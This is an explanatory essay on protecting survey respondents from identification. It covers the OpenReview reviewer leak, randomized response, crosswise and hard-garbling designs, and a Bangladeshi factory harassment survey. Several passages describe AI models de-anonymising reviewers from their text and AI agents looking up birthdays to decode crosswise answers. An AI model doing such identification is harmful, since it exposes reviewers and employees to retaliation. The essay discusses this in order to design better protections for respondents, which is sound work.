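Many AI research conferences run peer review on a platform called OpenReview, which keeps reviewers' names from authors. On 27 November 2025, the organisers of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) learned that a bug was exposing the identities of reviewers, authors and area chairs, who oversee groups of reviewers. OpenReview fixed the bug within about an hour. An hour after that, the organisers heard that a dataset with details of 10,000 ICLR submissions was circulating. All the public copies they knew of were offline by 1 December.

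According to the organisers' later account of the ICLR review process, someone used the flaw to collect the names and then released them for a large share of the submissions. Reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment began arriving immediately afterwards.

These reports are evidence about the harm in the decision model. Before the leak, a reviewer who worried about retaliation could only guess at how an angry author might behave. The leak gave many people reviewers' names for the first time, and some people used them at once. The reports aren't direct evidence about candour, because the reviewers wrote their reviews while they still believed that authors wouldn't learn who they were. Whether they wrote more cautiously the next time is a separate question.

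The conferences responded by trying to make the names less useful. ACL, the Association for Computational Linguistics, warned that anyone who used or shared the leaked information could have their papers rejected and be banned for several years. *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct*, from NeurIPS, another large AI conference, calls any exploitation of the names a serious violation. *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* reports that ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system, found nine papers where someone had obtained the identity of an area chair or senior area chair, and replaced them in case a negative verdict led to retaliation. It had no evidence that the papers' authors were responsible. It also promised that for the next few cycles, resubmitted papers would get new reviewers if the earlier ones' names had leaked.

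Replacing people whose names leak works when the organisers know who they are. The organisers would not know that an author had identified a reviewer by pasting a review into an AI model at home. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for more than half of the ICML reviews it was shown. If it guessed wrong, an author could threaten someone who had never seen the paper. A ban on retaliation would still apply, but nobody could enforce it until the reviewer discovered why the author had turned hostile.

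### Telling people the risk

Survey researchers at the University of Michigan ran a series of experiments in which they told people how likely it was that somebody would connect their names with their answers. These are the older experiments closest to the question of whether staff would answer differently if their employer told them that AI could identify them from their comments.

In a web experiment published in 2008, the stated risk of disclosure made no difference, under realistic conditions, to whether people said they would take part. The researchers had expected that telling people the risk was tiny would reassure them. In *Experimental Studies of Disclosure Risk, Disclosure Harm, Topic Sensitivity, and Survey Participation* (2010), Couper, Singer and colleagues then tested whether people were ignoring the risk because nobody had mentioned what disclosure might lead to.

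In one experiment, members of an online panel each read eight imaginary survey invitations. The analysis covered the 4,603 people who noticed that the invitations differed. Some invitations gave the risk of being identified as one in ten, one in a million or zero, and others did not mention it. Each mention of risk came with an example of harm, such as a partner finding out about an affair. A one-in-ten risk lowered people's willingness to take part by about half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 when the topic was leisure or work, and by about 0.7 points when it was sex or money. The topic mattered far more, since willingness was about three points lower for sex and money than for leisure and work, whatever the risk.

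Couper and colleagues then mailed real questionnaires to 8,000 people across the US, with cover letters that varied the topic, the risk and whether the letter listed possible harms. Of the questionnaires that were delivered, 28.3% came back.

| Stated chance of identification | Returned, no harm listed | Returned, harms listed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 31.9% | 24.0% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 29.9% | 28.7% |
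| Not mentioned | 28.6% | – |

Listing the harms reduced returns, but the level of risk had no significant effect on its own. Couper and colleagues concluded that people respond to the harm and not to its probability. Taken literally, that would undermine the decision model, in which a risk 100,000 times greater should matter a great deal.

Couper and colleagues' figures can be read in a way that fits the model better. When the letter listed no harms, a higher risk did not lower returns. When it did list harms, returns were 4.7 percentage points lower at the one-in-ten risk than at the one-in-a-million risk, a bigger difference than chance would usually produce between groups of about 1,300. The model predicts this, because if people have no harm in mind, the probability of harm has nothing to multiply. But they didn't set out to test that comparison, and choosing two cells from a table after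 seeing the results makes it easy to mistake chance for a pattern.

A notice to employees about AI would probably have the same effect as the letters that listed harms, even if it listed none, because someone asked to rate her manager already knows what he does to people who cross him. Couper and colleagues similarly suggest that the sensitive topics in their own study may have brought possible harms to mind even when the letter didn't mention them. In that case, a notice about AI would silence the staff of vindictive managers more than other employees, and departments would be ranked in the wrong order.

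The Michigan experiments, however, measured whether people took part, not whether they told the truth. People who returned the questionnaire skipped questions equally often whatever the letter had told them about risk and harm. That is mildly reassuring, but a frightened respondent can answer every question falsely. Strangers can also throw away a letter from a university, whereas an employee whose manager wants a 100% response rate may feel obliged to answer, and is then more likely to shade the truth.

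Ong and Weiss did measure honesty, but they compared a questionnaire that nobody could link to a student with one that the researchers could. For most staff, AI makes a smaller difference, raising the chance of identification from small to somewhat larger, and it is quite uncertain whether anyone will try to identify them. The 49-percentage-point gap that Ong and Weiss found is therefore better treated as close to the most that fear of AI could do than as a forecast. But it could also underestimate the effect if people react to the idea of identification regardless of how likely it is.

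A direct test would give the same survey to two randomly chosen groups of staff, one of which would first read a true notice about what AI can do with their comments. The survey would need at least one question whose answer the researchers already knew. For example, they could ask whether the manager had held the monthly meetings that company policy requires, and compare the replies with his calendar.

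## Randomized response and plausible deniability

Editing a comment protects its author only until someone identifies her. Survey researchers let chance decide part of each answer, so that even a manager who identifies an employee's form can't be sure what the employee really thinks.

A respondent has plausible deniability if the recorded answer could have come about without her giving it as her own. She can have plenty of it even with her name on the form, because it depends on what the answer proves, not on whether she is anonymous. The van checker's unsigned comment about the fridge logs leaves her no deniability once Martin recognises her.

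Each answer in a randomized response survey slightly shifts the odds that the respondent did what the question asks about. If an answer revealed nothing about the person, adding up thousands of them would reveal nothing about the group. *Charting the Scientific Landscape of Indirect Estimation Models in Doping Prevalence Research*, a review of surveys about doping in sport, therefore slightly overstates the protection when it says that someone who knows how an athlete answered still cannot tell whether the answer was an admission or a denial.

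### Warner's spinner

Randomized response is a survey method in which the respondent uses a private chance device to decide how to answer. It goes back to Stanley Warner's *Randomized Response* (1965). Warner argued that people would cooperate more if their answers revealed less, even to the interviewer. In his version, everyone belongs to group A or group B, and the interviewer hands over a spinner that points to A with probability p and otherwise to B. The respondent spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says only "yes" or "no" to whether the arrow points to her own group.

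An employer could use the same method for a statement such as "My manager has told me to sign for checks I didn't do." With probability p, the device asks the employee whether the statement is true of her. Otherwise, it asks whether the statement is false of her. Let π be the share of staff of whom it is true. They say "yes" with probability p, and everyone else says "yes" with probability 1 − p. The overall share of "yes" answers, λ, is therefore

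λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

The employer chose p and can count λ, so it can solve for π:

π = (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

Suppose p is 0.75 and the statement is true of 200 out of 1,000 employees, so π is 0.2. Of those 200, 150 say "yes". Of the other 800, 200 say "yes". The employer sees 350 "yes" answers, so λ is 0.35. It subtracts 0.25 and divides the remaining 0.10 by 0.5 to get 0.20. This is the true share, but the employer hasn't learned which 200 employees the statement is true of.

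If p is 1, the method is just a direct question. If p is 0.5, everyone says "yes" half the time whatever the truth is, and the employer learns nothing. Warner described lowering p from 1 towards 0.5 as passing the burden of cooperating from the respondent to the interviewer.

### How much a "yes" proves

Of the 350 "yes" answers in the example, 150 came from people for whom the statement was true. A manager who learns that an employee said "yes" should therefore put the chance that it is true of her at 43%, up from 20% before he saw the answer. If she said "no", he should put it at 8%.

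An employer can lower p to give respondents more cover, but its estimate then becomes less precise. The table shows both effects when the true share is 20%. The standard error is the typical size of the estimate's random error.

| p | Chance that a "yes" is true of the person | Standard error with 40 respondents | Standard error with 4,000 respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct question) | 100% | 6 points | 0.6 points |
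| 0.9 | 69% | 9 points | 0.9 points |
| 0.75 | 43% | 15 points | 1.5 points |
| 0.6 | 27% | 39 points | 3.9 points |

Deniability also depends on how common the problem is. If the statement is true of 60% of a department's staff, a "yes" at p = 0.75 means an 82% chance that it is true of the respondent. With the same spinner, staff therefore have the least deniability in the departments where the problem is most common.

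### The cost in accuracy

With n respondents, the standard error is

√(λ(1 − λ)/n) / (2p − 1)

At p = 0.75 the employer divides by 0.5, which doubles any chance error in the share of "yes" answers. Warner calculated that if half the population belongs to group A, an interviewer needs about 400 people at p = 0.75 to get a standard error of 5 percentage points, compared with about 100 for a direct question that everyone answers truthfully.

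The table treats the 40 respondents as a sample from a larger workforce. If they are the whole department and everybody answers, a direct question has no sampling error, but the spinner alone still produces a typical error of about 14 points. If the statement is true of eight of the 40, roughly one survey in twenty would give an estimate below zero. Warner acknowledged that impossible estimates could occur but considered them a remote possibility in large samples.

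People may lie when asked a question directly. Warner compared the resulting error with the noise that randomized response adds, for 1,000 respondents of whom 60% belonged to group A. He assumed that everyone answers truthfully with the spinner but that some members of group A deny membership when asked directly. If 10% of them do, the direct estimate is 6 points too low. The mean squared error, which combines bias and chance error, is then 82% smaller for randomized response than for the direct question at p = 0.8, but 62% larger at p = 0.6, where the added noise outweighs the gain in honesty.

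The result of this comparison depends heavily on group size. Suppose the true share is 20% and p = 0.75. With 4,000 respondents, randomized response is more accurate than a direct question if at least 7% of the people affected would hide it when asked directly. With 40 respondents, about 73% would have to hide it.

The courier firm's billing and dispatch departments each had 40 people. About a third of the way through the scale of complaints, 30% of billing staff and 60% of dispatch staff had a serious complaint, but dispatch looked better run because its staff feared their manager and shaded their answers. If all 80 people answered honestly with a spinner set at p = 0.75, dispatch would come out worse than billing in about 92% of surveys, tie in about 3%, and come out better in about 5%. The estimates for each department would still be poor, and the calculation assumes that frightened staff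 trust the spinner.

### Forced answers and birthdays

Researchers have since invented many variants. In forced response, the respondent might roll a die and say "yes" on a one, say "no" on a six and answer truthfully on any other number. In the crosswise model, the respondent is given a sensitive question and a harmless one, such as whether her mother was born between January and March, and reports only whether her two answers are the same or different.

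One formula covers all of these designs. Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, explain it because they adapt randomized response to hidden signals in AI-written text. Let a be the chance that someone with the sensitive trait gives the telltale answer, and b the chance that someone without it does. Then

π = (λ − b) / (a − b)

Respondents have deniability when b is greater than zero, because people without the trait then sometimes give the telltale answer too. Differential privacy quantifies this protection.

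With the die, a is 5/6 and b is 1/6. In the crosswise model, "different" is the telltale answer. If a quarter of birthdays fall in the chosen months, a is 0.75 and b is 0.25, the same as with Warner's spinner at p = 0.75. But respondents never have to say "yes" to something they haven't done, and neither "same" nor "different" sounds like a confession.

### Whether people answer more honestly

All these formulas assume that respondents follow the instructions, and the method is worthwhile only if it makes them more honest. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, 2004) combined 35 years of tests. In six studies, researchers already knew the truth about each respondent, for example from official records. On average, 38% of answers were wrong with randomized response and 49% with other methods.

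The results behind that average varied a lot. The figure for face-to-face interviews was 42%, so the advantage of randomized response was only four points, and each figure had a standard error of about ten points. In two of the five studies with a comparison group, randomized response did worse than an ordinary interview. Everyone in the six studies had the sensitive trait, so the studies could detect false denials but could not show whether the method also made people without the trait appear to have it.

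Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues also analysed 32 studies that compared randomized response with other methods without knowing respondents' true answers. They counted the randomized response estimates as more valid for 168 of 226 questions, and the method's advantage was larger for more sensitive questions. This is encouraging for workplace feedback, since people can lose their jobs for criticising a manager. But much of the variation between studies remained unexplained.

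In *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann (2018) tested both kinds of error. They recruited 6,505 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to play one of two dice games for a chance to win $2. In the guessing game, players privately predicted a roll and then said whether they had been right. An honest player has a one-in-six chance of being right, so the researchers could calculate that about 25% of players cheated, but not which ones. In the other game, players won by rolling a six, and the software recorded the roll. About 5% of them cheated.

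Höglinger and Jann then asked people whether they had been honest, using a direct question, forced response, the crosswise model, or a design in which some people answer a harmless, unrelated question instead.

| | Guessing game | Roll-a-six game |
|---|---|---|
| True share of cheaters | about 25% | about 5% |
| Direct question | under 5% | about 5% |
| Forced response | under 5% | slightly below zero |
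| Unrelated question | under 5% | about 5% |
| Crosswise model | just over 15% | about 13% |

In the guessing game, only 10% of the cheaters admitted it when asked directly. Forced response did no better, and the unrelated-question design raised the figure to 15%, a difference that could be due to chance. The crosswise model raised it to almost 30% but also classed 11% of the honest players as cheaters, and 12% of those in the roll-a-six game. None of the three methods classified people more accurately overall than a direct question.

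About 70% of the cheaters in the roll-a-six game admitted it when asked directly, probably because they realised that the software could show whether they were lying. All the other methods did worse, although the differences might be due to chance. Höglinger and Jann suggest that deniability lets people lie, as well as tell the truth, without risk. The students in Lelkes and colleagues' study, whose reports were less accurate under complete anonymity, may have behaved similarly.

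The players faced no consequences for admitting that they had cheated. An employee who criticises her manager has far more to fear and therefore more to gain from deniability, so the results may understate how much the method could help at work. The results raise more concern about whether people follow the instructions, because a frightened employee can misread a questionnaire as easily as a Mechanical Turk worker can.

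### The innocent "yes"

An estimate below zero means that fewer people said "yes" than chance alone should have produced. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments on why this happens. In most of them, randomized response gave lower estimates than direct questions, and in several the estimate was negative. Respondents feared that a reader would take an innocent answer for an admission. The problem disappeared when the behaviour was desirable, or when the researchers merely described it that way. A small change to the method, designed to ease this fear, reduced the problem.

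In the forced-response design, a person who has never stolen from her employer must still say she has if she rolls a one. If she says "no" instead, the researcher subtracts a forced "yes" that she never gave, and the estimate comes out too low. *Modeling Evasive Response Bias in Randomized Response* (Sayed, Cruyff and van der Heijden, 2024) cites a 1982 experiment in which the researchers fixed the device's outcomes in advance, and 25% of respondents said "no" when they were supposed to say "yes". If a quarter of people refuse like this, the estimate falls to about 14% when the true share is 20%, and to about −6% when the true share is zero.

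Review articles give different impressions of how often randomized response works. *Unraveling honest responding*, a systematic review of ways to reduce socially desirable answers, reports that 42% of experiments with randomized response and related techniques reduced such answers significantly. But eight of the 11 randomized-response experiments it covers came from John and colleagues, who were looking for conditions in which the method fails.

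Even when people become more truthful, the employer may learn less, because the device adds noise to their answers. Blume, Lai and Lim (2013), in *Eliciting Private Information with Noise*, modelled respondents who dislike lying but also dislike being thought to have a stigmatised trait, and used payments to give laboratory participants these preferences. Randomization made people with the trait answer more truthfully, but overall the interviewer could infer less from the answers than from replies to a direct question.

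### Why a higher estimate can mislead

Researchers rarely know the truth about their respondents, so they usually judge a method by whether it finds more of the undesirable behaviour than a direct question does. This "more is better" standard makes sense if people's only error is to deny things they have done. By this standard, the crosswise model would have been the best method in Höglinger and Jann's comparison, because it gave the highest estimate of cheating in both games. In the roll-a-six game, that estimate was more than twice the true figure.

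Random answers can produce the same result. Suppose nobody in a firm has falsified a log, but 20% of staff don't understand the crosswise question and tick a box at random. Half of them choose "different", as do a quarter of the other staff, whose answers depend on their mothers' birthdays. In total, 30% choose "different", which the formula converts into an estimate that 10% of staff have falsified a log. Random answering would explain the false positives in the dice games if between a fifth and a quarter of honest players did it. Höglinger and Jann suspect confusion rather than carelessness, because honest players did not make the same mistake with the direct question.

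*Functionality of the Crosswise Model for Assessing Sensitive or Transgressive Behavior* (2021) reviews 45 crosswise studies. Of these, 39 relied on the "more is better" assumption that higher estimates are more accurate, and 17 of those concluded that it does not always hold. Only one study could check each person's answer against the truth, and only eight assessed the effect of respondents not following the instructions. In another of the studies, 103 Germans answered crosswise questions about three diseases that nobody had, and the estimated rates were 2%, 5% and 21%.

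The review nevertheless concludes that the crosswise model beats direct questions, and by a wider margin on more sensitive topics. It has no direct measure of sensitivity, so it treats a behaviour as more sensitive the further the direct estimate of its prevalence lies from 50%. But random answers pull every crosswise estimate towards 50%, which inflates estimates of rare behaviour most and hardly affects those near 50%. Confused respondents would therefore produce much the same pattern as respondents who were more honest about sensitive topics.

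*A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model* (Schnell and Thomas, 2021) compared 141 items from 33 publications. Crosswise estimates were on average 4.9 points higher than direct ones, but the difference was smaller in samples of the general population than among highly educated groups such as students. Confusion alone would probably produce a larger difference in the general population, so some of the gain among students may come from more honest answers. A firm that surveys van drivers as well as managers should expect a smaller gain than the published average.

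Researchers can check some answers by randomly splitting the sample and reversing the odds of the harmless question in one half. If everyone follows the instructions, the two halves should give the same estimate. The estimates differ if people favour one of the two boxes, but random answering goes undetected because it pulls both estimates towards 50% equally. *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024) adjusts for this, and attributes random answering to respondents who don't understand what "same" and "different" mean.

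### People who always say "no"

Some respondents say "no" whatever the device tells them. A researcher can estimate how many do this by giving two random halves of the sample different odds. Suppose that 10% of people always say "no", 15% follow the instructions and have the trait, and 75% follow them and don't have it. With Warner's method, at p = 5/6, 25% say "yes", and the usual formula estimates that 12.5% have the trait. At p = 2/3, 35% say "yes", and the estimate is 5%.

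If everyone followed the device, the two halves would give the same estimate apart from chance, so the gap shows that some people are ignoring it. The researcher can solve two equations, one from each "yes" rate, to recover the 15% and the 75%, and the remaining 10% must be the people who always say "no". Nobody knows how many of them have the trait, so the true share is between 15% and 25%.

Sayed and colleagues compared this approach with one that uses several sensitive questions instead of two sets of odds. They also developed a version for pairs of questions that ask whether people have ever done something and whether they did it in the past year. Applying it to Dutch surveys on doping, they estimated that 6.4% of 2,269 male gym users and 7.1% of 1,050 elite athletes always said "no". On any given question, most people who always say "no" are not lying, because the truth and the device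 would often lead them to say "no" anyway.

This kind of correction needs many respondents. Sayed and colleagues calculated that if 90% of people have never done what the survey asks about, it needs about 10,000 respondents to have a good chance of detecting that 5% always say "no". With two pairs of questions instead of one, it needs about 4,000. A department of 40 is far too small, so its managers couldn't tell whether a low estimate meant that few people had done it or that people were afraid to admit it.

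### Once an AI system has found the respondent

Suppose an AI system matches each form to the employee who filled it in. If an employee used a spinner with p = 0.75 and answered "yes", the manager knows her answer but may be only 43% sure that the statement is true of her. This protection does not weaken as AI improves, because no model can work out where a spinner stopped if nobody else saw it.

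Keeping the outcome of the randomizing device secret matters more than keeping the respondent's name secret. In Höglinger and Jann's survey, the harmless questions were about the birthday of the respondent's mother or father. Anyone who finds that date can work out the sensitive answer. For example, if a woman's mother was born outside the chosen months, her answer of "different" means "yes" to the sensitive question. When they ran the study in 2013, a stranger would have had to identify the respondent and then look up her parents. An AI agent with web search might now do both, and an employer already knows its staff's own birthdays.

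A device on a screen also requires trust. The gym users in the Dutch survey watched the words "yes" and "no" swap places between a circle and a square, clicked to stop them, and reported which shape held their true answer. The software controlled where the words stopped, so whoever ran it could in principle have recorded the outcome. Staff who don't trust their employer's survey firm would do better to toss a coin or roll a die at home, provided they follow the result.

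Randomized response protects only answers to fixed questions. If the van checker answers with a spinner and then describes her Fridays at Harbour Road in the comment box, the spinner no longer helps her. The method also doesn't hide that she took part, or what she ticked for her office and length of service.

Deniability also doesn't help against a manager who doesn't need proof. In a department of 40 where eight people have a complaint, a spinner at p = 0.75 produces 14 "yes" answers on average, eight of them from people with no complaint. A manager who punishes everyone who said "yes" punishes more contented staff than critics. John and colleagues' respondents therefore had reason to fear that somebody would misread an innocent "yes", and the argument that randomized response unravels inside organisations also starts from that fear.

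Only nine people sign the courier firm's temperature logs. If all nine answered honestly using a spinner, the estimate would typically be off by two or three people, so the firm couldn't tell whether none, one or three of the log-books had been falsified. Asking 4,000 drivers and checkers at many firms the same question would show how common the practice was to within a percentage point or two, which an industry regulator might find useful. But to know which vans to check, the firm would still need somebody to say that it happened on Fridays at Harbour Road.

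## Garbling answers after they are given

Frightened respondents can ignore the spinner or die that randomized response depends on. With hard garbling, the survey system does the randomizing instead. After respondents answer, the system changes a random share of the "no" answers to "yes" but never changes a "yes". A manager who finds a "yes" beside an employee's name can't tell whether the employee complained or the system changed the answer.

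### What the system changes

The flip rate is the share of "no" answers that the system changes. Suppose a firm asks 1,000 employees whether their supervisor has harassed them, and 57 say "yes". With a flip rate of 20%, the system changes about 189 of the other 943 answers, so the firm sees 246 "yes" answers. The formula for randomized response recovers the true share if *a* is 1 and *b* is the flip rate. Here it gives (0.246 − 0.2) / 0.8, or just under 6%.

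Hard garbling adds less noise than a spinner. In a department of 40 where eight people have a complaint, a 20% flip rate typically produces an error of about 7 percentage points, half the error of a spinner set at p = 0.75. A refinement called blocking reduces the error to about 3 points by picking exactly eight of the 40 people in advance and recording a "yes" for them whatever they say.

Hard garbling gets some of this precision by protecting respondents less. In that department, a recorded "yes" is genuine 56% of the time, compared with 43% for Warner's spinner. A recorded "no" is always genuine, so hard garbling fails the strict form of differential privacy that the spinner meets.

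### Why randomized response unravels

Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, argue that randomized response works no better than a direct question where people fear retaliation. An employee with no complaint gains nothing from a recorded "yes" and might suffer for it, so she says "no" even when the die roll requires a "yes". Once everyone without a complaint does this, a "yes" reveals a real complaint as clearly as it would in reply to a direct question, so people with complaints stop reporting them.

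Hard garbling can't unravel in this way, because a fifth of the records show "yes" even if every employee says "no". A manager who orders his whole team to say "no" will still find "yes" answers in the data, and he can't tell from them who disobeyed.

Chassang and Zehnder tested the theory in a laboratory with 720 participants. As expected, hard garbling drew out more information than direct questions. But randomized response worked much better than the theory predicted. In the 2019 version of the paper, they show that a standard model of players who reason imperfectly can account for this. In further sessions, participants could learn from other people's experience, and their behaviour moved closer to the theory's predictions.

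This suggests that randomized response might work in a one-off survey but fail in an annual one, once staff have talked about what happened to people who said "yes". It can also unravel in a single survey, though, since a quarter of the respondents in the 1982 experiment refused to give a forced "yes".

Some laboratory participants also made false accusations, which caused a small but persistent bias in the estimates of how much each method helped. The formulas for hard garbling can correct for false reports created by the system, because the flip rate is known, but they can't correct for false reports made by participants.

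### The factory experiment

The first test outside a laboratory was at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh with more than 25,000 workers. Its senior managers wanted to hear from workers directly and eventually to set up a continuous reporting system. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 2,245 workers at two of the company's plants. Women from a Bangladeshi research institute telephoned the workers outside working hours and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened them or harassed them physically or sexually in the past year.

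Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned workers to nine combinations of three survey features. Some workers answered directly, while others answered under hard garbling with a 20% flip rate. Some interviewers first chatted about family and hobbies to build trust. Some interviewers left out the questions about the worker's section, production line and supervisor, so that leaked data would be harder to trace.

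| How interviewers asked about harassment | Questions about team and supervisor | No extra chat | Short chat | Long chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | Asked | 412 | 190 | 188 |
| Directly | Left out | 197 | 189 | – |
| With hard garbling | Asked | 416 | 188 | 195 |
| With hard garbling | Left out | – | 270 | – |

Interviewers using hard garbling explained to workers that the system would record every "yes" as "yes", and at least one answer in every five as "yes" whatever people said. They then checked that each worker had understood. The results below are changes in percentage points from the control group, the 412 workers in the top left of the table above.

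| Type of harassment | Control group | Change with hard garbling | Change with fewer identifying questions | Change with a chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | +4.5 | +1.0 | +1.1 |
| Physical | 1.5% | +4.4 | +2.8 | −0.9 |
| Sexual | 1.8% | +4.8 | +0.5 | +1.9 |

Hard garbling raised reports of physical harassment by 290%, sexual harassment by 271% and threats by 45%. All three increases are very unlikely to be due to chance. The first two are so large partly because few people in the control group reported harassment; 1.5% of that group is only about six people. Comparing all workers who answered directly with all who answered under garbling still shows a nearly threefold increase, from 1.9% to 5.7% for physical harassment and from 2.8% to 7.7% for sexual harassment.

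Collecting fewer identifying details, the usual way to make a survey feel safe, had only a weak effect. The rise in reports of physical harassment may have been due to chance, and the other two changes were smaller still. One reason may be that the interviewers had called workers on telephone numbers supplied by the factory's HR department, so workers could still be identified even when the survey left out the supervisor's name. But the estimates are imprecise, and a real effect of several points remains possible.

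Hard garbling, a short chat and fewer identifying questions may work better together. Among workers who got all three, reporting rose by more than the sum of the separate effects, though the difference was clearly larger than chance only for threats. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that garbling helps only people who trust the interviewers to carry it out as described.

Hard garbling affected men's answers more than women's, raising reports of threats by 12 points among men and 3 among women. Reports of sexual harassment rose by 9 points among men and 4 among women, but there were too few men to rule out chance as the cause of that gap. Chatting first seemed to encourage women and put men off, possibly because every interviewer was a woman, but these effects weren't statistically clear either.

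About two-thirds of the workers who reported sexual harassment when asked directly said they had already reported it through the factory's own channels. From this, Boudreau and colleagues estimate that the firm would have known of sexual harassment against 1.9% of its workers, a quarter of the 7.7% reported under garbling.

### Whether the extra reports are true

Nobody had an independent record of who had been harassed, so the experiment relies on the assumption that a higher number of reports is more accurate. That assumption can fail, as it did with the crosswise model, where confused respondents also raised the estimates.

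Confusion about the method could produce a similar pattern. The three increases are all between 4.4 and 4.8 points, although threats were over five times as common as the other two in the control group. If about 5% of the workers with nothing to report had misunderstood the method and said "yes", reports would have risen by about that much on every question.

Boudreau and colleagues checked whether confusion could explain the increases. Of the workers assigned to hard garbling, 8.8% got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. Treating all of those workers as having answered "no" reduced the increases to between 3.6 and 3.8 points, which were still statistically significant. So confusion explains at most part of the effect, unless many workers answered both questions correctly without understanding the method.

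The garbling script also told workers that the system made it safe to report a problem, and that reassurance alone might have made them more willing to report one. To test this, interviewers asked everyone another sensitive question directly, which was whether a supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. Workers who had just been through hard garbling were no more likely to say "yes" than the others. This is evidence against a general rise in trust, though Boudreau and colleagues accept that it isn't conclusive.

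Workers might also have used the protection of garbling to falsely accuse a supervisor whose job they wanted. Factories usually promote only people with at least eight years of schooling, so workers with this motive should mostly have at least that much. The effect of garbling was not consistently larger among workers with that much schooling.

### How much a recorded "yes" proves

If supervisors have harassed 5.7% of workers and all the victims say so, the value of a recorded "yes" as evidence depends heavily on the flip rate. The last column below is for a supervisor looking at the answer of someone he knows he has harassed, and assumes that half of his victims would report him.

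| Flip rate | "Yes" answers per 1,000 workers | Genuine "yes" answers | Chance that a "yes" is genuine | Chance for the supervisor's own victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66 | 57 | 86% | 99% |
| 5% | 104 | 57 | 55% | 95% |
| 10% | 151 | 57 | 38% | 91% |
| 20% | 246 | 57 | 23% | 83% |

An outsider who obtained the data and assumed that a "yes" was a real complaint would be wrong about three times in four at a 20% flip rate, but usually right at 1%.

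The supervisor, by contrast, sees 60 "yes" answers from 100 women he has harassed, 50 from women who reported him and ten that the system changed from "no". If only ten of the women reported him and the system still changed a fifth of the other answers, just 36% of the "yes" answers would be genuine. Garbling therefore gives victims less cover as more of them report.

In the decision model, the van checker stays silent if she expects £300 of harm from speaking, because she expects only £100 of good. Boudreau and colleagues use a similar model, but in theirs the harm grows with how sure the manager is that she meant to complain. Suppose the harm is proportional to his certainty. If Martin thinks a "yes" has a 23% chance of being genuine, her expected harm falls to about £70 and she speaks. If he knows what he told her to sign and puts the chance at 83%, her expected harm is about £250 and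 she stays silent.

Hard garbling also makes it less safe to answer "no", because the system may still record a "yes". A respondent who keeps quiet therefore avoids only 80% of the risk. This helps persuade people with a complaint to make it, but it exposes people with nothing to report to a risk they can't refuse. Boudreau and colleagues looked for signs that this upset workers in Bangladesh and found none. Workers assigned to garbling were no more likely to drop out before a second interview two weeks later, and their mental health and job satisfaction were, if anything, slightly better. But no answers had leaked, so no worker had yet suffered for a falsely recorded "yes".

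### One in a hundred or one in five

A lower flip rate would make reports much more useful to an employer, if workers were still willing to speak. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2025), in *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, planned to test this with 5,377 workers at three to five Bangladeshi factories that supply an international clothing company. About a third would answer directly, a third under a flip rate of 1%, and a third under a rate of 20%.

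Theory predicts more reports at 20%, because each "yes" proves less. Boudreau and colleagues had no firm expectation. They thought workers might value any deniability at all, especially if someone who obtained leaked data would know that the system had changed some answers but not how many. Workers might also find small probabilities hard to judge, or prefer a method that gives the firm clearer information.

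If workers reported as much at a 1% garbling rate as at 20%, employers would have a strong reason to choose 1%. But at that rate a "yes" is genuine about 86% of the time, so workers would be speaking up with very little protection. Employers would be getting candour from workers who overestimate their protection, as a survey firm does when it calls a confidential survey anonymous.

The plan also deals with two weaknesses of the first experiment. All the workers would hear security assurances as similar as possible, so a difference in their answers could more safely be attributed to garbling. Interviewers would also ask whether an accident had killed anyone at the factory, which the researchers could check against newspaper coverage. If garbling produced more "yes" answers to that question too, confusion or lying would be the likely cause.

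In pilots in 2024 and early 2025, garbling again raised reports of all three kinds of harassment. The researchers planned the main interviews for late December 2025 to February 2026. The trial's public registration (Boudreau 2026) still listed it as in development in January 2026, and the team does not appear to have published results since.

### Acting on a noisy report

A firm that acts on a complaint can expose the person who made it, even if nobody leaks anything. If the courier firm audits the fridge logs at Harbour Road only after a complaint about them, Martin will know when the auditor arrives that someone complained. He also knows who checks the vans on Fridays, so he can guess who it was.

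Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, analyse this problem as a game between an organisation, a possible wrongdoer, and a witness he can threaten. If the organisation acts only when the witness complains, he can infer the complaint from its action and punish the witness. In the published version, *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, they conclude that an organisation that responds too closely to reports shuts down communication. It has to act sometimes without a complaint, and sometimes not act on one. The courier firm could audit Harbour Road whenever there is a complaint and one time in five when there isn't.

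They suggest that an organisation first make its responses noisy enough that witnesses are willing to complain, while the consequences are still mild, and then increase the consequences without tightening the link between complaint and response. Boudreau and colleagues regard the factory experiment as the first step, since the only consequence of a complaint was a change in the totals that senior managers saw. Nobody has tested the second step in a real organisation, so it is unknown whether workers would keep reporting, or start to lie, once a "yes" could have consequences for a supervisor.

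A single recorded "yes" can't justify punishing anyone. At a 20% flip rate and the factory's rate of physical harassment, about three in four would be "no" answers that the system had changed. Boudreau and colleagues suggest milder responses, such as sending the supervisor on a training course, reviewing his work more thoroughly or moving the worker to another team. Dismissal would need a separate investigation. An ambitious colleague would also gain little by getting a supervisor sent on training, whereas linking recorded complaints to promotion would invite false ones.

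Adding up reports about the same supervisor gives a firm more evidence. Suppose a supervisor has 25 workers. If he has harassed none of them, the system still records about five complaints. If he has harassed five and all five report it, the system records about nine. But a blameless supervisor would get nine or more about 5% of the time, so in a firm with 100 blameless supervisors, about five would have at least as many complaints as the harasser.

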